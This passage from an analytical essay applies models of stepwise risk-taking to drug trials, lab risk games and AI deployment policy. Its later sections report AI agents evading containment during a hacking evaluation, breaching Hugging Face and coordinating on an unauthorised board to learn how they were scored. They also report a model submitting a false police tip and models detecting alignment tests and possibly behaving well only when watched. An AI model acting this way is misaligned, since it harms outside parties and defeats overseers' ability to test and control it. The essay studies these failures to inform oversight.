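Even where the sign exists, it is hard to read from a short record. Suppose a healthy lake carries half of each year's disturbance into the next, and a lake close to tipping carries 70 percent. An observer estimates this share from yearly measurements and raises the alarm if the estimate exceeds 60 percent. The standard error of the estimate is about √[(1 − a²)/n], where a is the true share and n the number of years. After correction for the bias of short records, the error rates are roughly these:

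| Years of data | False alarms from healthy lakes | Missed alarms from lakes close to tipping |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 27% |
| 50 | 21% | 16% |
| 200 | 5% | 2% |

If one lake in ten is close to tipping, only 31 percent of the alarms after 50 years of data are genuine. A researcher who tests the method only on lakes that later collapsed will find that it gave warning in 84 percent of them, and may not notice how many alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a lake is close to tipping from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

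These rates apply only if the observer knows what healthy and endangered lakes look like, which ecologists can learn from other lakes. For a danger that nobody has met before, there is no record to use in choosing the cut-off, and no way to find out how often the alarm fails.

In Diekert's model, fear of an unknown threshold helps the users of a shared reservoir hold back. He ends his paper by asking whether it would still do so if they could learn the threshold's location safely, a question he leaves to future work. Warnings that would help a single owner might therefore help a group less.

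### Raising the dose of a new drug

Doctors who give a new drug to people for the first time face something close to the reservoir problem. A higher dose may work better, but at some unknown dose the drug does serious harm. Doctors almost always begin with a very low dose and raise it in steps, a policy that is not optimal in the basic model.

In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive the first dose. If none of them has a severe side effect, three new patients receive a higher one. If one of them does, another three receive the same dose, and the increase goes ahead only if none of those three has one. Two or more cases among the first three stop the increases. If each patient has a chance p of a severe side effect, the chance of moving on to the next dose is

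(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The chance that the trial goes past a dose is 91 percent when the dose's risk is 10 percent, 49 percent when it is 30 percent and 17 percent when it is 50 percent. For a drug whose five doses have risks of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, the trial has only about a 5 percent chance of going past the fifth. It will usually stop at or before that dose, after a few patients have become ill.

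The design works because side effects are graded. Sensitive patients react at doses that others tolerate, and mild symptoms often come before severe ones. A small overdose tends to do less harm than a large one, which is a reason to raise the dose in small steps even without warnings. If a drug were harmless to everyone at the first four doses and disastrous to everyone at the fifth, the trial would proceed through the first four and then harm all three patients given the fifth.

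The trial of TGN1412 in London on 13 March 2006 went wrong at the first dose. Its maker, TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases with the drug, an antibody that strongly activates immune cells called T cells. Six healthy men received it and two received a placebo, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug were having a violent immune reaction called a cytokine storm. All survived, some with permanent injuries.

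The dose looked extremely cautious when judged by the monkey data. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, puts it at one five-hundredth of 50 milligrams per kilogram, the highest dose that had not harmed monkeys. (Another review, *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, reports that the men received the no-harm dose itself, which does not fit these figures.) Such a dose is a small first step only if monkeys and people react alike. Human T cells carry the drug's target differently from monkey T cells, so the first step was very large in its effect on people.

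The danger gave a faint warning. *TGN1412*, an account of the drug's development, notes that the monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules behind the storm, and treats this as a reason for more caution. Before the trial, however, it was only a minor effect in healthy animals. Warnings are often hard to recognise because people don't yet know what the danger is.

Even after the TGN1412 trial, safer tests did not immediately reveal the drug's danger. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control added the drug to blood samples and saw no cytokine storm. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, gives a possible reason: the drug activates T cells only if the stem of the antibody is also engaged, which researchers seem to have underestimated. A simple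 test can miss a danger like this by leaving out a condition the drug needs to cause harm.

The rules changed in three main ways:

- Scientists led by Gordon Duff, whom the British government had asked to investigate, recommended giving the first dose of a risky new drug to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before treating anyone else. CORDIS's *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* summarises their advice.
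- A European guideline of 2007 called for basing the first dose of high-risk drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, instead of the largest amount harmless to animals.
- It also called for tests on human tissue before the trial.

The infusions were ten minutes apart, so all six men had the drug in their blood before anyone could see how the first would react. Waiting a few hours after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five men but not the first, because waiting limits how many people take the drug without making the first dose safer.

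How long to wait depends on how fast the harm appears. In 1993 the antiviral drug fialuridine caused five deaths and two liver transplants in a trial, although tests in several animal species had shown no sign of the problem. The damage took weeks to appear, so a day's pause after the first patient would not have helped. In 2016 a trial in Rennes, France, killed a healthy volunteer and led to a revision of the European guideline. The trial had raised the daily dose in steps, as it should, but four groups took up to 20 milligrams without serious harm or any warning before the group on 50 milligrams fell ill.

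Cases like these are rare among first trials, and the long record of safer ones is good evidence that most drugs give graded warnings. That record is much weaker evidence about dangers with no precedent. Doctors know roughly how drugs poison people because they have tested so many drugs. They can also put one volunteer at risk before the others. An owner with one reservoir has no spare on which to try the next level, so catastrophe may come without any serious warning.

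### Balloons and bombs

Psychologists study the same problem with a game called the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. A player earns a few cents for each pump of an on-screen balloon and can stop and collect the money at any time, but loses the money for that balloon if it bursts. De Groot (2020), in *Burst Beliefs*, describes the standard version, in which the bursting point is equally likely to be any pump from the first to the 128th. If the balloon has not burst earlier, the chance that it bursts on pump i is 1 / (129 − i). The hazard rate therefore rises with each pump, as it does under the reservoir's uniform prior, and here too each step reveals only whether the disaster has happened.

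Planning k pumps earns an average of k(1 − k/128) pumps' worth of money, so the best plan is 64 pumps, which carries a 50 percent chance of a burst. *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* cites research in which younger adults typically pumped about half that many times. Stopping at 32 pumps lowers the chance of a burst to 25 percent, but expected earnings are a quarter below the maximum.

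This looks like strong caution, but part of it may come from how researchers count. They usually average only the balloons that survive, because a burst ends the turn before the player reaches the intended number of pumps. If a player aims for 32 pumps on half the balloons and 96 on the rest, the average aim is 64. But the balloons with the lower aim survive three times as often, so the average over the survivors is 48.

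Pleskac, Wallsten and colleagues (2008) removed this bias in *Development of an Automatic Response Mode to Improve the Clinical Utility* by asking players to state the number of pumps in advance. They also found that players took more risks when told the best strategy and shown where each balloon would have burst. In *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART*, the instructions gave 64 as the best number of pumps. People without depression then chose 63 on average, and people with major depression chose 51. Much of the apparent caution in the standard game is probably ignorance, because players aren't told the odds. People facing an unprecedented danger can't be told the right number either.

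*The “bomb” risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) comes closer to a direct comparison of one leap with many small steps. People saw 100 boxes, one of which contained a bomb. Each box they collected was worth 10 euro cents, but anyone who collected the bomb earned nothing. In the one-shot version, people chose how many boxes to collect. In the step-by-step version, a computer collected one box a second until they told it to stop. The experimenters drew the bomb's position only afterwards, so people learned nothing about it while collecting.

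Collecting k boxes pays off with probability (100 − k)/100, so collecting 50 maximizes expected earnings in both versions. People who value each extra dollar less as they gain more should stop sooner. With the square-root payoff from the reservoir example, the best number is 33, or one third of the range. The reservoir's owner chooses the same fraction when survival has to come before use.

| Version | Participants | Average boxes collected | Expected earnings at that number, relative to the best |
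|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 84 | 43.7 | 98.4% |
| Step by step | 269 | 46.5 | 99.5% |

The difference of about three boxes could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when Crosetto and Filippin left out the most extreme choices. People seem to take about the same total risk whether they face it all at once or a little at a time, as they should when splitting the risk changes nothing. But earnings vary so little around the best number of boxes that a moderate mistake costs only a few cents.

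In another version the bomb exploded as soon as someone collected it, so each safe box gave the same yes-or-no information as a safe step in the reservoir. The best stopping point hardly changes, because surviving is no reason to revise the plan. The experimenters had placed the bomb in box 62. Of the 122 people who played, 20.5 percent were still going after 61 boxes, compared with 11.9 percent in the ordinary step-by-step version. The difference is not statistically significant, though it may be a sign that safe steps encourage people to go on.

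Repetition had a clearer effect. Over five rounds of the step-by-step version, the average rose from 44 boxes to 51, although participants did not see where the bomb was until the end. Only about 30 percent kept all their choices within ten boxes of each other. In a pilot where people saw the bomb's position after a practice round, it strongly influenced their next choice, even though it did not help predict where the next bomb would be. Real warnings and lucky escapes may well affect people similarly if they cannot tell which are informative.

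Doubling the value of each box made people more cautious, and the typical participant then stopped at 40. The largest expected gain was still only 5 euros, so this is weak evidence about decisions where people could lose everything. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence*, which covers 237 studies of the balloon task and 51,932 participants, found that people who repeat the task get fairly similar scores, but that these scores have little or no connection with the risks they take elsewhere. Players of these games also know that a bomb or a burst is possible, that they will lose only a small sum if it happens, and that they can carry on afterwards.

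## Deploying AI systems whose dangers are unknown

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep making their systems more capable without knowing at what point they become seriously dangerous, if they ever do. Most economists who have modelled this problem assume that the technology itself is either harmful or harmless, and that society must decide how widely to use it before finding out which. They disagree about whether to adopt the technology quickly or hold back, mainly because they make different assumptions about how society finds out.

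### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. With probability p, the new technology has badly harmful uses, in which case a disaster arrives at random, at a constant rate λ. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage, and each has a chance η of being unable to switch back to the old one.

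Since every quiet year is good news, p falls as time passes:

dp/dt = −λ p (1 − p)

In their example, p starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so if a disaster is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average.

Write O and N for a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N for their growth rates, ρ for the discount rate and D for the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly assume that D is at least 1. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should use it when

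N − O > pλη [O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's extra output. On the right, pλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, and the bracket is the present value of what the sector would then lose.

Sectors with little to lose should adopt first. In the example, D ranges from 1 to 5, η is one half, ρ is 4 percent and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Solving the condition with these numbers gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology.

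| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Adoption if it grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption accelerates because the damage a planner can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to p. When p falls from 4 to 2 percent, the tolerable damage about doubles.

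The last column shows that the faster technology takes longer to spread to every sector, even though it is worth using sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities and lasts forever, so a trapped sector loses the equivalent of 71 years of its current net damage at 2.6 percent growth, and 500 years at 3.8 percent. Waiting a year gives up only that year's extra output. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that this result depends on the damage growing. If the damage stays fixed, adoption should be much quicker, and a faster technology should spread faster.

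Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms count a damage of 4 as 2, and a damage of 5 as about 2.2. In the slower-growing case, these firms would have adopted the technology in about 92 percent of sectors after 30 years, compared with a best share of 29 percent.

Unlike in the reservoir case, using the new technology doesn't bring the disaster any closer. Avoiding the technology doesn't prevent the disaster either, but it leaves less to damage when the disaster arrives. Until then any sector can switch back freely, so the planner need only ask each year whether that year's gain is worth that year's exposure. Starting with a small step loses no information, because the planner would learn just as much by not using the technology at all.

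### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a paper published in its final form in 2025, removes that free information. In his model there are two periods. A planner chooses a share x of full adoption in the first, and each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. With probability p, AI also does damage D per unit, which is more than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period is x. After a first period with no sign of harm, the probability that AI is harmful is therefore

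p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + 1 − p]

Gans rewrites Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in the same form:

p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + 1 − p]

The dispute is over whether to replace λ with x in the formula for learning about the harm. With λ, the planner learns about the harm as time passes, as if a laboratory were studying it, which Gans calls "lab learning". With x, the planner learns about it only through use, and so learns nothing without adopting the technology.

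Suppose first that adoption is reversible. With full adoption at the start, the planner finds out everything and drops AI in the second period if it is harmful. With a discount factor of β, this is worth

b − pD + β(1 − p)b

which is positive if p is below (1 + β)b / (D + βb). If p is higher, the planner should never adopt. The advice to go all the way at the start or never resembles Diekert's, but the reasons differ. Here a large step is attractive because it reveals more and the planner can undo it.

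If adoption is irreversible, the planner may prefer a partial first step. The table gives the best first-period adoption when b is 1, D is 5 and β is 0.9. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful technology, whatever the level of use.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
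|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| 23% | 0% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns differ only in where the information comes from. At a 15 percent chance of harm, both kinds of learning justify holding back, but a planner who can rely on a laboratory should wait entirely, while one who learns from use should go almost three quarters of the way. At 23 percent, learning from use is a reason to adopt a technology that the planner would otherwise avoid. (The 2024 draft contains slips in two cut-offs, which would make adoption look worthwhile up to a 46 percent chance of harm in the reversible case and 27 percent in the irreversible one. The payoffs in the proofs give 32 and 23 percent.)

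Neither side claims that its assumption always holds. In an earlier draft, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) explain that they made learning independent of adoption partly to keep the model tractable. They add that early adoption might increase the risk or help people to learn. Gans accepts that laboratories work well for products such as drugs, but doubts that they can reveal harms that depend on how people respond, such as the effect of AI on students' motivation or the effects of a new social media algorithm that looks harmless at first.

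*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives a formula that covers the range between these positions. If a developer releases a system to a fraction s of the users needed for a conclusive trial, the chance of learning about its risks is s^α. With α near 1, a trial on 1 percent of that number has about a 1 percent chance of revealing the risks, much as in Gans's model. The chance is 10 percent with α at 0.5 and 63 percent with α at 0.1. As α approaches zero, even a very small trial becomes almost as informative as a full release. Much of the disagreement over whether to hurry or wait is therefore about α, which probably differs from one danger to another. For example, a handful of testers may be enough to discover that a system can write harmful software, but not to discover how it affects an election.

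Gans's case for speed is also weaker for very large losses. In his model, learning can raise the acceptable probability of harm by a factor of at most 1 + β, which is less than two. If the damage is 100 times the benefit, the acceptable probability rises only from 1 to 1.9 percent. A loss that ended everything in the first period would also leave nobody to use the information. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and attacks on computer systems, which he says have precedents. In an article for general readers, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

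### What safety is worth

The largest possible loss is human extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept, and how much the planner should pay to remove that risk. In their model, growth rises from 1.75 percent a year to perhaps 30 percent if AI takes over the economy's main decisions, but the AI may have goals that lead to extinction. The takeover cannot be tested beforehand or reversed.

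A planner with a discount rate of 3 percent and a payoff equal to the logarithm of consumption would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The same planner would give up about 25 percent to remove a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

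The first figure sounds less extreme when converted into time. At 30 percent growth, an economy makes up a loss of 87.5 percent in about seven years. By the same calculation, the planner would accept delaying the takeover by about eight years if that removed the whole 10 percent risk.

If the risk can't be removed, the same planner would accept up to a 45 percent chance of extinction to get the faster growth. Growiec and Prettner consider a more risk-averse planner realistic, one for whom extra consumption can add only a limited amount to welfare. That planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of extinction.

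This second limit depends heavily on the choice of units. The tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. On that scale, the more risk-averse planner already has more than 99 percent of the best possible payoff and almost nothing to gain from growth. If the multiple were 50 instead, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent. The planner with logarithmic payoffs would still give up to 75 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk, down from 87.5 percent. The case for spending a lot on safety therefore depends much less on the choice of units than any particular figure for tolerable risk does.

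### What went wrong in 2026

Diekert's result assumes that each step either causes a catastrophe or gives no sign of danger, and that a catastrophe is immediately obvious. In 2026, AI systems failed in ways that did not fit these assumptions.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was evaluating the agents' hacking skills internally, with reduced safeguards. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. The main cause of the episode, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", was a highly capable, unreleased research model.

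Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an attack lasting several days, in which about 700 agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

This failure was survivable, and investigators learned from it what the agents could do, how they cooperated and which controls had failed. The reservoir's owner learns much less from a safe step. People can learn from such a failure and change what they do next, which is evidence against applying the once-or-never rule directly to AI. The failure also supports Acemoglu and Lensman on one point, because it happened before any public release of the main model involved. But learning in the laboratory was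 not safe, because the harm reached outsiders.

Probing for a danger is useful only if someone acts on the results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a problem on 27 June, but that the company failed to act on this and several other signs. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

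Another failure went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, a small model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that detecting and disclosing the incident took two months. Anthropic stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

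A company that raises capabilities every few months may start the next step before it has discovered what went wrong in the last one. In Liski and Salanié's terms, each step leaves a legacy, so a month without visible problems is little evidence that the step was safe. The delay here was in noticing the harm, which is easier to shorten than a delay before the harm occurs.

One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might also be the last. The record of past failures can't settle whether it is, because no record can include a failure that nobody survived. Even a long list of survivable failures shows only that some dangers give warning, and is little help in estimating what share of them do.

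### When a model suspects a test

When using an AI system is dangerous and waiting alone teaches little, the option of testing it before release can make it right to wait, as with the free test of the reservoir. But unlike rock in a geological test, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

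Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is unsafe, and that a test catches 90 percent of unsafe models that don't suspect they are being tested. A model that passes has only about a 2 percent chance of being unsafe. But if unsafe models suspect a test 96 percent of the time and always behave well when they do, the test catches fewer than 4 percent of them, and a model that passes still has a 19 percent chance of being unsafe.

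This is close to the worst case. A model can suspect that it is being tested without believing it, and may behave no differently as a result. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) provides some evidence for this. When researchers replayed a test in which an older Claude model had attacked a real software project, telling the model that the target was a real person did not reduce the attacks. Newer models attacked less often, but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising tests, and the two explanations predict very different behaviour after release.

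A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only in tests. If it misbehaves despite that suspicion, that is strong evidence of danger. Tests can still show what a model can do, provided it tries its best, and that may be enough to rule out some dangers without trusting its intentions.

### Releasing a system in stages

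Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator either allow an AI system's release or first require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or require withdrawal. The researchers cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, as an example of such a trial.

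They prefer a required trial to a tax because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. A developer who expects no harm expects to pay no tax on it, so will release the system anyway. The regulator could compensate with a higher tax, but it would need to know how optimistic the developer was, whereas a required trial works without that knowledge.

In this model, the harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, so releasing a system to 1 percent of the population does 1 percent of the harm of a full release. The trial also provides information, and the regulator can withdraw the system afterwards. If these assumptions hold, staged release reduces the expected damage.

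Staged release would not reduce the risk from a hidden threshold, such as the number of dependent users above which a system becomes harmful, unless there were warning signs first. It also offers little protection where a single user, or the system itself, could do the full damage. The July attack needed no public users. Staged release reduces that kind of risk only if the first users are trustworthy and the developer can contain the system, which the trial was partly meant to test.

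### Keeping systems internal

A developer can also use a system only within the company instead of releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that staff at both companies were discussing this for their strongest future models.

The policy clearly helps if the danger comes from outsiders, such as criminals who want help with a cyberattack. It does much less about a system that might act against its developers' wishes, because such a system could do the most damage on the developers' own computers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

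An internal model may also be raising the level of risk out of sight. If it helps to build a stronger successor, the company is still probing, but fewer people can notice trouble. In Gans's terms, the company has reduced x and with it the chance of discovering a harm that appears only in use. Internal use reduces the risk only if the company can watch the system closely and doesn't use it to build stronger systems in the meantime. A company that watches closely but keeps building has changed who is exposed to the early steps, while everyone remains exposed to the later ones.

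### Waiting between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to slow the rate at which AI systems become more capable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, along with outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

Waiting without learning anything new only postpones the risk. If each of ten generations of AI systems has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 percent, whether developers build them over two years or five.

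Waiting can be more useful if harm from the present model takes time to notice. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has already done something seriously wrong that nobody has noticed. The table shows how far that probability falls if nothing is found, depending on how long such a problem takes to notice on average.

| Average time to notice | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
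| Two months | 4% | 2.5% |
| One year | 8.6% | 8.0% |

The two-month row matches the delay in the police tip case, but one case is a poor guide to the average, and people are especially likely to have missed the failures that take longest to find. The figures also assume that the model is in real use during the wait and that someone is looking for failures. If developers put the model aside for 90 days, a lack of reported failures is no evidence that it is safe.

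With Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic payoffs, postponing the faster growth from AI by 90 days is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to about 9.75 percent. So little is lost by waiting that the main question is whether it would reduce the risk at all.

However much people learn during a waiting period, it reduces the total risk only if somebody is willing and able to stop afterwards, or if people use the time to make the next model safer. The power to block training may therefore matter more than the length of the wait. The rule would also have to bind rivals, since in the race between two states described earlier, one side's restraint gives up the prize without preventing the danger. The wait must also provide information about the next model as well as the present one. If a new ability appears abruptly in the stronger model, 90 uneventful days with the weaker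 one won't reveal it, just as another season of pumping at a level already known to be safe won't reveal where the danger begins.
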